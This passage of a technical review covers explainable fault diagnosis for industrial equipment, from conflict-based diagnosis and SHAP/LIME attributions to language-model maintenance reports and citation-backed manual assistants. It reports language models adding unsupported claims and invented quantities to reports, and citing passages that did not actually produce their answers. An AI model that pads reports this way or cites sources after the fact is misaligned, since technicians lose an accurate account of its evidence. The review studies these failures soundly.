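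The model's categories for an observation can also be too coarse. Many industrial motors run on three-phase power, which arrives on three live wires. If one wire is dead, a meter across the other two can still show normal voltage while the motor hums and does not start. A model that accepts only "voltage present" or "voltage absent" will again wrongly diagnose a faulty motor.

De Kleer and Williams also assume that measured values do not change, which excludes intermittent faults. A contactor that occasionally sticks could stop the motor at 10:00 and close normally at 10:05, when the technician measures the voltage. If the software combines the stopped shaft at 10:00 with the voltage at 10:05, it will rule out the contactor, and the method never brings back a candidate it has ruled out. The technician can avoid this by checking the shaft and the voltage at the same time.

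The preference for minimal diagnoses can hide a root cause. Reiter notes that people normally expect components to fail independently, in which case a single fault is more likely than a combination. But if misalignment has ruined the pump's bearing, and the damaged bearing is enough to explain the vibration, the minimal diagnosis includes only the bearing and omits the misalignment.

Missing an inference is safer than getting the model wrong. De Kleer and Williams show that if their program fails to draw some inferences, it only keeps more candidate diagnoses than necessary. But a false statement about the machine can eliminate the correct one. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, consider model-based methods best suited to small systems with few inputs, and warn that disturbances missing from the model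 drastically reduce performance.

Large systems also produce explanations that are hard to read. If each component is either working or faulty, five components have 32 possible combinations of states, and 20 have more than a million. Listing only the minimal diagnoses shortens the result, but deriving a single conflict may still involve dozens of equations. A screen can first show the observation that ruled out the last alternative diagnosis and let the technician open the earlier steps.

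### Combining equipment models with learned ones

To save the labour of writing accurate equations, some recent systems keep the logic of conflicts but learn the machine's behaviour from data.

*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) starts from a structural model, which specifies which quantities each equation connects but does not need exact parameter values. The software uses this model to find the smallest parts of the machine that can be tested separately. For each part, neural networks learn from fault-free recordings to predict a sensor reading. The difference between the measured and predicted values is called a residual. If the residual is large, at least one of the components involved in that test should be faulty, so those components form a conflict set.

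False alarms are especially harmful here because they can rule out the real fault. Suppose the motor has failed, but noise triggers a test that covers only the contactor. The resulting conflict set, {contactor}, makes the contactor the only minimal diagnosis and removes the motor. Without the false alarm, both would have remained candidates.

To reduce this risk, Mohammadi and colleagues train several networks for each test. Every network predicts a value and the amount of random variation to expect around it. The software then reports one of three results:

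- **Out of range:** the networks disagree too much, which suggests that the machine is running under unfamiliar conditions.
- **No conclusion:** the networks agree, and the residual is within its threshold.
- **Fault detected:** the networks agree, and the residual is above its threshold.

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.576 times the predicted standard deviation. Suppose three networks predict motor currents of 19.8, 20.0 and 20.2 amps, each with a standard deviation of 1 amp. The threshold is then about 2.6 amps, so a measured current of 26 amps counts as a fault. If the networks had predicted 14, 20 and 27 amps, the software would have discarded the test. A small residual leads to "no conclusion" because a faulty part can behave normally under the present load.

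Mohammadi and colleagues report consistent improvements in simulated and industrial case studies. With their method, a technician can follow the reasoning from an alarm to the list of candidates, but not the neural network's calculation of the expected current. Agreement between the networks does not prove that they are correct, since networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake.

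Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis*, learn the system description as well. Their software analyzes recordings of normal operation and connects two sensors in a graph when one's past readings help predict the other's. When some readings become abnormal, it treats them as symptoms and looks for disturbed influences between sensors that could explain them. For example, a leaking pipe changes the readings of several healthy sensors. The software then finds the minimal hitting sets and ranks them using the graph neural network's attention weights, which represent the importance the network assigns to each influence. The ranking depends on how much these weights change when the researchers retrain the network on data from the faulty period.

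Ozgunay and colleagues report that the method finds the true faulty components and ranks them highly. It assumes that the sensors work and that the fault is strong and persistent, so it would search the rest of the machine for the cause of a broken sensor's readings. The learned graph can also be wrong. Two temperatures may help predict each other only because both follow the weather, and the hitting sets would then depend on a connection that does not exist in the machine. The ranking is even less certain because, as Ozgunay and colleagues acknowledge, researchers dispute whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions. Before a technician can check the result, somebody also has to identify the physical part that an influence corresponds to, such as the strainer between an inlet pressure sensor and a flow meter.

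## Which sensor readings influenced the model

A classifier trained on sensor data computes a diagnosis by multiplying and adding the readings using thousands of numbers set during training. A technician cannot interpret those numbers individually, and the classifier has no rule that it could display instead. To explain a diagnosis, engineers usually study how the trained classifier's output depends on its inputs, without changing the classifier itself.

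Suppose the plant gives the pump a new classifier with two inputs, the overall vibration level and the temperature of the bearing housing. The classifier gives a bearing defect a score of 0.70. The available methods explain different things about that score:

| Method | Question it answers | Invented answer for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (SHAP) | How much did each reading raise or lower this score, compared with reference readings? | Vibration added 0.25 and temperature 0.15 |
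| Local surrogate (LIME) | How would small changes in these readings affect the score? | An extra 1 mm/s of vibration would add 0.04 |
| Gradient and saliency maps | Which parts of a recording or image affect the score most? | Two short bursts in the vibration signal |
| Permutation importance | Which inputs does the classifier need across many diagnoses? | Shuffling the vibration readings raises the error rate from 4% to 19% |
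| Counterfactual | Which different readings would have changed the diagnosis? | At 58 °C instead of 71 °C, there would have been no alarm |
| Similar past cases | Which earlier readings resemble these, and what did people find? | Three recordings, two of them from pitted outer races |

### Shapley values for two readings

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's profit among its members according to what each contributed. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) treats a model's inputs as the members and its output as the profit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CS-SHAP*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

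ψᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S of inputs that does not contain i

Here *n* is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and *v*(S) is the score when the classifier has only the readings in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before *i* if the inputs are added in random order. The second is the change in the score when reading *i* is added to S.

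Suppose the pump's classifier gives these scores:

| Readings available | Score for a bearing defect |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Vibration only | 0.60 |
| Temperature only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Two inputs can arrive in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half:

ψ(vibration) = ½ × (0.60 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.25

ψ(temperature) = ½ × (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.15

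The two attributions add up to 0.40, which is the difference between the score with neither reading and the score with both. On their own, vibration would add 0.30 and temperature 0.20, or 0.50 in total. Together they add only 0.40 because their effects overlap, and the formula subtracts half of the 0.10 difference from each.

Without the vibration reading, the score would fall by 0.20, from 0.70 to 0.50. The 0.25 does not measure this drop, though it is easy to misread it that way.

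The number of sets of inputs doubles with every additional input. Ten inputs form 1,024 sets and thirty form more than a billion, so software normally estimates the values from a sample of them.

### The choice of baseline

The classifier needs both readings to run, so when SHAP leaves out one or both, it substitutes values from a set of reference recordings, runs the classifier with each substitution, and averages the scores. The 0.30 is therefore the average score over the reference recordings, and the attributions explain why this pump's score differs from that average.

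Changing the reference recordings changes the attributions. Suppose the housing is at 71 °C, and an engineer replaces a full year of recordings with recordings from hot summer days. The new recordings have the same range of vibration levels, but their housing temperature is always close to 71 °C, so filling in a missing temperature from them makes no difference to the score. The score with neither reading rises to 0.50, the same as with temperature only, and the score with vibration only rises to 0.70, so vibration now gets an attribution of 0.20 and temperature gets zero.

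Both results are correct because the housing is hot compared with the rest of the year but not with other summer days. A screen that shows attributions should therefore state the comparison, for example "compared with this pump's normal readings since May".

### Sensors that measure the same thing

Suppose the plant mounts a second accelerometer beside the first, and the classifier uses whichever reading is higher. Both sensors pick up the same vibration, so either one alone has the same effect as the original sensor. With the original reference recordings, the score is still 0.70, but the Shapley values are now 0.13 for each accelerometer and 0.13 for temperature. On a bar chart, temperature looks as important as either vibration sensor. The two accelerometers' values add up to 0.27 for vibration, close to its original share, so a screen should group sensors that measure the same thing.

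Related sensors also cause trouble when the software fills in missing values. A pump's motor current normally rises with its flow. If the software keeps today's high current and fills in a low flow from another day, the classifier may receive a combination that the pump never produces. The classifier will still return a score, which the software will include in the average.

Permutation importance has a similar problem. The software shuffles one sensor's readings among the test recordings and measures how much the classifier's errors increase. If another sensor carries the same information, the errors may hardly increase, so both sensors can look unimportant.

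Maged and colleagues demonstrated several methods on simulated data with ten features, two of which were combinations of others. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, ranked the features quite differently from LIME. Maged and colleagues attribute this to the forest's ranking covering the whole data set, while LIME's covers one sample. The redundant features may also have contributed.

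### Small changes and highlighted regions

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the present readings and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation. Copies closer to the real readings count for more. Their weight is

π = exp(−d² / σ²)

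where *d* is the distance from the real readings and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 37%, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 2%.

LIME's result can differ greatly from SHAP's. Suppose the classifier's score jumps when vibration passes 4.5 mm/s and then stays level. If the pump is at 9 mm/s, small changes in vibration don't affect the score, so LIME with a small σ gives vibration a coefficient near zero. SHAP gives vibration a large share because most of the reference readings are below 4.5 mm/s. A technician who saw only the LIME result could wrongly conclude that vibration had not affected the score.

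LIME also works less well when a machine has no fault. Cummins and colleagues, in their review of explainable maintenance, describe a test on simulated aircraft engines in which LIME picked out features that matched the physical fault late in an engine's life, but had more difficulty with fault-free periods.

For a neural network, software can calculate the effect of a small change, called the gradient, directly from the network's equations. Colouring every point of a recording or image by its gradient produces a saliency map. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. This deals with the level stretch above 4.5 mm/s, where small changes have no effect, but the result depends on the baseline. Grad-CAM works with networks that scan their input for local patterns. It uses the gradients at the last scanning layer to highlight broad regions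 that favoured the diagnosis.

Comparisons of these methods give conflicting results. Cummins and colleagues describe a study of vibration data in which Grad-CAM highlighted the features researchers had marked as important beforehand, while LIME highlighted unimportant ones. In the *CS-SHAP* experiments, Grad-CAM's results on vibration signals were too coarse to be useful. A method that works well on one kind of data may therefore need to be tested again on another, including for whether its output is faithful to the network.

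### Counterfactuals and past cases

A counterfactual describes different readings that would have led to a different diagnosis. It can show a technician that a result was close to the limit. If a temperature 2 °C lower would have prevented the alarm, it makes sense to check the temperature sensor before opening the pump.

But changing a reading can clear the alarm without repairing the machine. Pointing a fan at the housing, for example, might lower the temperature from 71 to 58 °C but would leave the outer race just as damaged. Some counterfactuals are also physically impossible, such as a lower motor speed with the same supply frequency and load.

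Past cases are easier to relate to the work, because a technician can look up what somebody found inside the other machine. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares the new readings with stored ones and chooses the most common diagnosis among the closest matches. Using only a few matches makes the result specific but dependent on individual cases, while using too many brings in cases unlike the present one. Prototype networks instead compare the input with a small set of representative examples. Cummins and colleagues describe one that diagnoses vehicles from their trouble codes. Its developers tested it by asking people in an online survey how understandable it was.

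In both designs, the similar cases help produce the diagnosis. A plant can also add a separate program to an ordinary classifier to search for similar cases. The cases this program finds may support the diagnosis, but they had no influence on it, and the screen should make that clear. Their usefulness also depends on the quality of their repair records.

### Why a highlighted waveform is hard to use

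Many neural networks for bearing diagnosis take the raw vibration signal, or waveform, as input. At 20,000 samples a second, a ten-second recording of the pump contains 200,000 values, and a standard attribution method gives each one a score. Decker and colleagues (2023) show such scores for a bearing recording in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* and conclude that an observer can hardly work out from them how the network found the fault.

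A moment in a recording does not correspond to a part of the machine, so a highlighted burst at 3.217 seconds might be a ball hitting a pit or somebody closing a door nearby. Regular spacing between bursts identifies an outer-race defect, but noise often hides that spacing.

Engineers look at the signal's envelope, the outline of its rising and falling strength. The envelope leaves out the high-pitched ringing of the housing and keeps the rhythm of the knocks. The envelope spectrum shows how strong each repetition rate is. A technician can compare the rate of a highlighted peak with the rate expected from the bearing's dimensions.

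The expected rate follows from the way the bearing rolls. The inner ring turns with the shaft and carries the balls round with it, while the outer ring stays still. If nothing slips, the balls circle the bearing at

½ × f_shaft × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

turns a second. Here *d* is the diameter of a ball, *D* is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls, and φ is the angle at which the balls press against the track. The balls travel at less than half the shaft's speed because the inner track is smaller than the circle through their centres. In each turn, all *n* balls pass over a defect in the outer race, so the rate of knocks is

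f_outer = (n/2) × f_shaft × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

The newer pumps have nine balls in this bearing. With d/D = 0.2, φ = 0 and a shaft frequency of 29.5 hertz (Hz, or cycles a second), the result is

f_outer = 4.5 × 29.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 106.2 Hz

The bearing in pump 4871 has eight balls, which gives a rate of 94.4 Hz. An assistant that opened the wrong manual would confuse this rate with another.

Decker and colleagues allow the real rate to differ from the calculated one by up to 2%. That gives a range of about 92.5 to 96.3 Hz for pump 4871 and 104.1 to 108.3 Hz for the newer pumps, so a technician can still tell the two apart. The recording has to be long enough, because standard frequency analysis can only separate rates that differ by at least roughly one divided by the recording's length in seconds, which is 0.1 Hz for a ten-second recording.

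### Comparing attributions with engineers' reasoning

Decker and colleagues compute attributions for the envelope spectrum from networks that take a raw waveform. They put a calculation in front of the trained network that converts the envelope spectrum, together with the remaining information about the signal, back into the original waveform. SHAP, LIME or a gradient method can then score each frequency in the spectrum without retraining the network.

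They also measured how much of the attribution fell on the outer-race frequency and ten of its multiples, the frequencies an engineer would examine. They trained three kinds of neural network on Paderborn University recordings of healthy and artificially damaged bearings at one shaft speed. The networks then had to detect real damage from accelerated wear tests, first at the same speed and then at a new one. For comparison, a simple baseline looked for a high share of energy at the outer-race frequencies.

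| Model | Faults detected: artificial damage | Real damage, same speed | Real damage, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 95.6% | 58.1% |
| Long short-term memory network | 99.3% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected network | 99.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Envelope baseline | 81.5% | 75.1% | 84.4% |

The training results gave almost no indication of which network would perform best on real damage, but the attributions were more informative. On faults that the baseline could detect, the convolutional network relied most on the outer-race frequencies, followed by the long short-term memory network. Ranking the three networks by this reliance gave the same order as ranking them by performance on real damage, though a random ranking would match one time in six.

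At the new speed, the convolutional network missed more than 40% of the faults. The baseline missed fewer, but about a third of its alarms were false, compared with fewer than 1% of the network's. The baseline also had an advantage because the researchers chose its alarm threshold separately for each data set.

A diagnosis can be correct even when its attribution agrees poorly with engineers' reasoning. When the networks detected faults that the baseline missed, they relied much less on the outer-race frequencies. A technician cannot tell from the attribution alone whether the networks found real signs of damage that envelope analysis does not show or relied on a peculiarity of the test rig.

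The envelope spectrum also leaves out the pitch at which the housing rings. Chen and colleagues developed CS-SHAP, which scores combinations of pitch and knock rate. In recordings from Case Western Reserve University, an inner-race defect and a ball defect both produced ringing at around 3,300 Hz. When SHAP scored pitch alone, this region received both positive and negative contributions. Including the knock rate separated the two faults. For a healthy bearing, part of the CS-SHAP score came from the absence of the patterns that inner-race and outer-race defects produce.

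### A predicted frequency to compare with the formula

An attribution can show that a network relied on vibration near 94 Hz, but somebody still has to calculate the expected frequency and compare the two. A separate group, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, built this comparison into the diagnosis. Their system, DENet, produces three results for each short segment of a vibration recording:

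- the type of fault and the classifier's confidence;
- a predicted fault frequency, which the software compares with the value from the bearing formula;
- the moments at which the signal contains short bursts.

The bursts only show an engineer where to look, because healthy bearings produce them too. The predicted frequency is a stronger check. If DENet diagnoses an outer-race defect in pump 4871, the expected frequency is 94.4 Hz, so a prediction of 93 Hz is consistent with the diagnosis, while 140 Hz contradicts it.

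Chen and colleagues tested the system on three public data sets:

| Data set | Classes and speeds | Diagnoses correct | Average frequency error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | 10 classes, one speed | 99.81% | Not evaluated |
| Paderborn | 3 classes, one speed | 98.68% | 6.17 Hz |
| Jiangnan | 4 classes, three speeds | 99.47% | 6.10 Hz |

They did not evaluate the frequency on the Case Western data because, at a single speed, the network could learn one number for each fault. To discourage this on the other data sets, they stretched or compressed some training segments in time and adjusted the correct frequency to match. On the Jiangnan data, the best fixed guess for each fault would have been wrong by 9.37 Hz on average, so the network used some information about speed.

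On the Paderborn data, the error rate rose steeply with the deviation between the predicted frequency and the formula:

| Deviation | Fault diagnoses | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 Hz | 14,315 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 5–10 Hz | 1,720 | 9 | 0.52% |
| 10–20 Hz | 658 | 11 | 1.67% |
| Over 20 Hz | 1,339 | 205 | 15.31% |

The classifier's confidence still separated wrong diagnoses from correct ones better than the deviation did. In a random pair of one wrong and one correct diagnosis, the wrong one had the lower confidence 98% of the time on the Paderborn data and 97% on the Jiangnan data. It had the larger deviation 97% and 87% of the time. The deviation can help identify errors when confidence is very high. Among Paderborn diagnoses with confidence above 0.99, 7 of the 905 with a deviation over 10 Hz were wrong, compared with 7 of the 15,960 with a smaller one. An expert would have to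 review all 905 diagnoses to find the seven errors in that group.

The frequency shown is the network's prediction, not a measurement. Chen and colleagues cut the four-second Paderborn recordings into 16-millisecond segments, only slightly longer than the time between two knocks from an outer-race defect. They presume that the network recognises the shape of the signal, such as how quickly the ringing fades, rather than measuring the knock rate. A screen should therefore label the figure "predicted", and a technician who needs the real knock rate should analyse a longer stretch of the recording.

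The comparison also depends on correct bearing data, so software that used the nine-ball manual for pump 4871 would flag a sound diagnosis.

More seriously, the check covers only segments that DENet classifies as faulty. In one run on the Paderborn data, it classified 182 segments from faulty bearings as normal. Chen and colleagues doubt that the frequency could reveal these errors, because the frequency and the classification come from the same internal representation of the signal and tend to be wrong at the same time.

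There are also two reasons to be cautious about the high accuracy figures. First, all the damage was artificial, and in the experiments by Decker and colleagues, networks that were almost perfect on artificial damage did much worse on real damage. Second, consecutive segments of a recording overlapped by half, so the same readings could end up in both the training and the test data.

### Putting the evidence into words

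DENet passes its results as a structured evidence record to a language model, which writes the maintenance report but does not make the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They prepared 498 evidence records, each paired with a report written by a larger model. They held back 200 pairs for testing and used the other 298 to fine-tune the small model, which means training it further on examples of the task.

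| Version of the language model | Reports with an unsupported claim | Reports with an invented quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 18% | 10% |
| Detailed instructions | 12% | 6% |
| Detailed instructions and one example | 10% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned | 2% | 0% |

All four versions copied the numbers in the record correctly. Their errors were in what they added, including invented estimates of how long the bearing would last. In one case, the record gave a predicted frequency of 74.63 Hz, an expected frequency of 76.32 Hz and one burst. The version with detailed instructions attributed the burst to an impact from the defect, although the record did not establish this and the instructions prohibited such additions.

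Three evaluators with experience in vibration analysis compared 100 pairs of reports without knowing which version had produced each report. On a five-point scale, they gave the fine-tuned version 4.50 for technical accuracy and the version with detailed instructions 3.54. The fine-tuned version also scored higher for readability and for the usefulness of its recommendations.

One of Chen and colleagues' scoring rules is questionable for maintenance work. It treats a request for further verification as a mistake when the confidence and the frequency match are both very high. By this standard, the fine-tuned model gave suitable recommendations in 96% of reports. But the confidence came from laboratory bearings, and a quick check on a real pump costs little compared with replacing the wrong part. The language model also cannot detect a wrong diagnosis, so it can describe a mistaken evidence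 record accurately and persuasively.

### Which methods researchers use and test

SHAP is the most common of these methods. Among the 102 papers that Cummins and colleagues reviewed, 18 used Shapley values and 12 used LIME. Four used Grad-CAM or its predecessor, and two used integrated gradients. Counterfactuals, prototypes and nearest neighbours appeared in one paper each. Their search dates from June 2023, but *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and colleagues, 2026) also found that SHAP and feature-importance methods were the most widely used. It reports that LIME has seen limited use, partly because it is difficult to apply at scale, and that heavy computation makes it harder to produce explanations in real time.

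SHAP's popularity is weak evidence that it helps technicians, because it is also convenient for researchers, working with any classifier and having a free software library. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) describes SHAP and LIME output as designed for developers and data scientists, and cites another review that found significant gaps in explanations for end users. Cummins and colleagues similarly found that many explanations had no intended audience other than the model's designer.

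Researchers test the explanations much less thoroughly than the classifiers. Cummins and colleagues counted more than ten measures of model performance in the papers they reviewed, but found that explanation quality had received less attention. Maged and colleagues still listed explanation quality as an open research question in 2026. *Human in the loop XAI for predictive maintenance*, a review of 63 articles published between 2019 and early 2025, identifies limited empirical research as a key gap.

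Cummins and colleagues highlight one study because it measured users' trust, which they describe as unusual in this field. In that study, 80% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted a rule-based system that predicts faults in water pumps. Their answers do not show whether the explanations would have helped them repair the right part.

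## Citations to manuals and repair records in language-model assistants

Sensor readings may point to the pump's bearing, but the number of balls in it, the procedure for removing it and the repair history are in documents. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) describes an assistant for the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172 light aircraft. It cites earlier research showing that technicians have to consult several sections in each of several manuals to find the data for their tasks.

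Language-model assistants usually search manuals and repair records with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software finds passages that seem relevant to the question, and the language model uses them to write an answer. Citations in the answer point to these passages. A citation can be wrong because of an error in splitting the documents into passages, retrieving passages, writing the answer or adding the citations.

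### Splitting documents into passages

The software first cuts each document into passages. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used passages of 100 words, partly because short passages are easier for people to check. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, used passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), with neighbouring passages overlapping by 50 tokens.

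Splitting documents by length can damage tables. Suppose the manufacturer's parts catalogue lists eight balls for pumps with serial numbers below 5000 and nine for pumps numbered 5000 or above. If a split separates the two rows, the assistant may retrieve only the nine-ball row. If the split also removes the column headings, nothing shows that 5000 is a serial number. *Structure-Aware Chunking for Tabular Data in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that ordinary splitting can even break a single row across several passages.

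A table can lose its structure even when it is stored in one piece. According to *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), the stored text omits the table's borders, and a language model cannot tell headings from entries if one heading covers two sub-columns. The paper's remedy is to turn the table into sentences, such as "In pumps with serial numbers below 5000, the bearing has eight balls."

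Splitting can also separate the steps of a procedure. If "isolate the power" ends one passage and "remove the coupling guard" begins the next, the assistant may retrieve only the second passage and cite it correctly. *Vision-Guided Chunking Is All You Need* (2025) reports that its splitting method kept such sequences and multi-page tables intact.

### Finding the right revision and the right machine

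An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, and the software returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, often the top five. Two revisions of the same manual page have almost identical wording, so this search can hardly distinguish them.

Huwiler and colleagues tested retrieval with 100 questions about 34 software documents that existed in several versions. On the 20 questions about the content of a particular version, ordinary retrieval led to correct answers 55% of the time. VersionRAG, which records the version of each passage and can limit the search to one version, led to correct answers on all 20. Over all 100 questions, accuracy rose from 58% to 90%. With the smallest of the three language models they tried, it rose only from 47% to 55%.

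The test also included ten questions about when a feature had disappeared, although no change log mentioned its removal. VersionRAG answered six of them, and the other systems answered at most one. A similar case for a pump would be a tightening torque that the manufacturer changed without listing the change.

The newest revision of a machine manual may not cover every machine, a problem that software documents mostly lack. If revision D is the newest pump manual but does not cover pump 4871, an assistant that always prefers the newest revision will still choose it for that pump. When a technician asks about "the pump" without giving a serial number, the assistant has to take the number from the open work order or ask for it.

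Repair records raise the same problem, because work orders for different machines often describe similar symptoms. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at the manufacturer Bosch that compares the question with each maintenance record field by field. A field that contains a code, such as a component number, scores 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A field that contains a description is scored by how similar the texts are. The assistant multiplies each score by a weight that maintenance experts have chosen and adds up the results.

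Suppose the pump number has a weight of 0.6 and the symptom a weight of 0.4:

| Work order | Number match | Symptom similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 4871, "runs rough" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Pump 5120, "strong vibration at bearing" | 0 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| No pump number, "strong vibration at bearing" | Field empty | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A search by symptom alone would have ranked pump 5120 above pump 4871, and the exact match corrects this. In the last row, a work order without a pump number wrongly ranks first, because the software rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 when a record has empty fields. Zhang and colleagues also penalize partial matches and combine the score with two other ranking methods, which may prevent this error.

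Retrieval can also return documents about the right machine but the wrong subject. In one of Bosch's examples, a welding station keeps producing scrap even after someone has replaced the electrodes. A keyword search returns documents about electrode maintenance because the question contains the word "electrodes".

### Writing the answer and attaching citations

The language model receives the question and the retrieved passages, but it can also draw on what it learned in training. If the passages do not give the number of balls, it may supply a typical number. Developers can instruct it to report when the passages are insufficient. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), a small open model given this instruction answered "I don't know" to between 17% and 37% of the questions, depending on the data set.

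Some systems add citations after the answer is written, by searching for passages that match each sentence. Others have the model cite passages as it writes. Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches using the 2023 version of ChatGPT. When it answered from memory and software searched for citations afterwards, the cited passages fully supported 27% of its sentences. When it wrote from five retrieved passages and cited them as it went, the figure was 74%. The answers were almost equally accurate, at 38% and 40% on the researchers' measure, so a reader could not have judged the citations by the quality of the answers.

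### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues measure citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their cited passages, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute to that support. A second language model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, decides whether the passages support a sentence. The function φ(*P*, *s*) equals 1 if the passages *P* together support sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise.

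- A sentence has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(all its cited passages, *s*) = 1.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(the other cited passages, *s*) = 1. In other words, *c* does not support the sentence alone, and the other passages support it without *c*.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant.

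An invented answer about pump 4871 could score as follows:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The knock rate matches an outer-race defect." | Parts catalogue (expected rate 94 Hz); vibration report (measured rate 94 Hz) | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| "A fitter replaced a bearing on this pump in February." | Work order 48213 ("bearing replaced"); lubrication schedule | Yes, by the work order | 1 of 2 |
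| "The old bearing had a damaged outer race." | Work order 48213 | No | 0 of 1 |

Two of the three sentences have support, so recall is 67%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. The last sentence is the most dangerous for the technician because it cites a real work order for the right pump, but that work order does not mention any damage.

The automatic scores agreed well with human judgments in Gao and colleagues' tests. Their precision rule handles partial support poorly, because it counts a passage that supports half of a sentence as irrelevant if the other passages support the whole sentence.

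An assistant's citations can have 100% recall and precision even when the source does not apply to the machine. For example, an assistant might write "The bearing has nine balls" and cite revision D, which supports the sentence, but the sentence is wrong for pump 4871. A separate test is needed to check which serial numbers a manual covers.

### Whether the cited passage produced the answer

A cited passage can support a sentence without having influenced it. Suppose the language model learned during training that a certain type of bearing has eight balls. It writes "eight", then looks for a passage containing that number and cites the parts catalogue. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the catalogue.

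Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

If a technician only wants a tightening torque, it is enough that the right manual supports the answer. Whether the model took its answer from the cited document matters more when the plant updates that document, because a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old value. It also matters when the assistant ranks hypotheses. If the assistant cites two earlier bearing failures, the technician will assume that the repair history influenced the diagnosis, but the model may have chosen the bearing first and found the work orders afterwards.

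Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built for answering with citations, on general-knowledge questions. They took a short phrase from an answer, added it to a different passage and asked the question again. They reasoned that the model should not cite a passage just because it contains a few words without context. When the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The 57% comes from one condition with planted words and does not describe ordinary citations, although the abstract presents it as a share of unfaithful citations.

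Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added four words of the answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

| Data set | Citations that moved to the altered passage | Share |
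|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

These rates are far below 57%. The control does not account for any of the difference, because the model never cited these passages for the same statements when the planted words were absent. However, the two experiments used different models and scoring rules. The rates also vary between data sets, which is a reason not to apply any of the figures to maintenance manuals. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. None was measurably more faithful, although the experiment could have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points.

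The interpretation is open to dispute. The altered passage contains the words the researchers planted, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites that passage. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. The test still shows that matching words can move a citation from a good source to a bad one. Such matches are common in a plant's records, where "bearing noisy" appears in hundreds of work orders.

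van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal values from one run into the other. This showed which parts of the network affected its tendency to add a citation. The decision relied heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The network's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the parts involved in citing by 20%, the model added more than 90% of its missing citations, and its answers hardly changed.

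A plant can run a simple version of such a test on its own assistant. Wallat and colleagues propose that a faithful system should change its answer or use other evidence if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document. An engineer could change "eight balls" to "ten balls" in a test copy of the parts catalogue. If the assistant still answers "eight" and cites the catalogue, it did not get the number from the catalogue.

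### Separating a user's guesses from observations

The technician's own messages are also a source, and they may contain mistakes. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) presents the Solution Investigator Agent (SIA), which diagnoses technical problems by asking questions. SIA treats "the pump hums but does not start" as an observation and "I think the non-return valve is faulty" as a conjecture. It can add a faulty valve to its list of hypotheses, but it does not count the user's suspicion as evidence.

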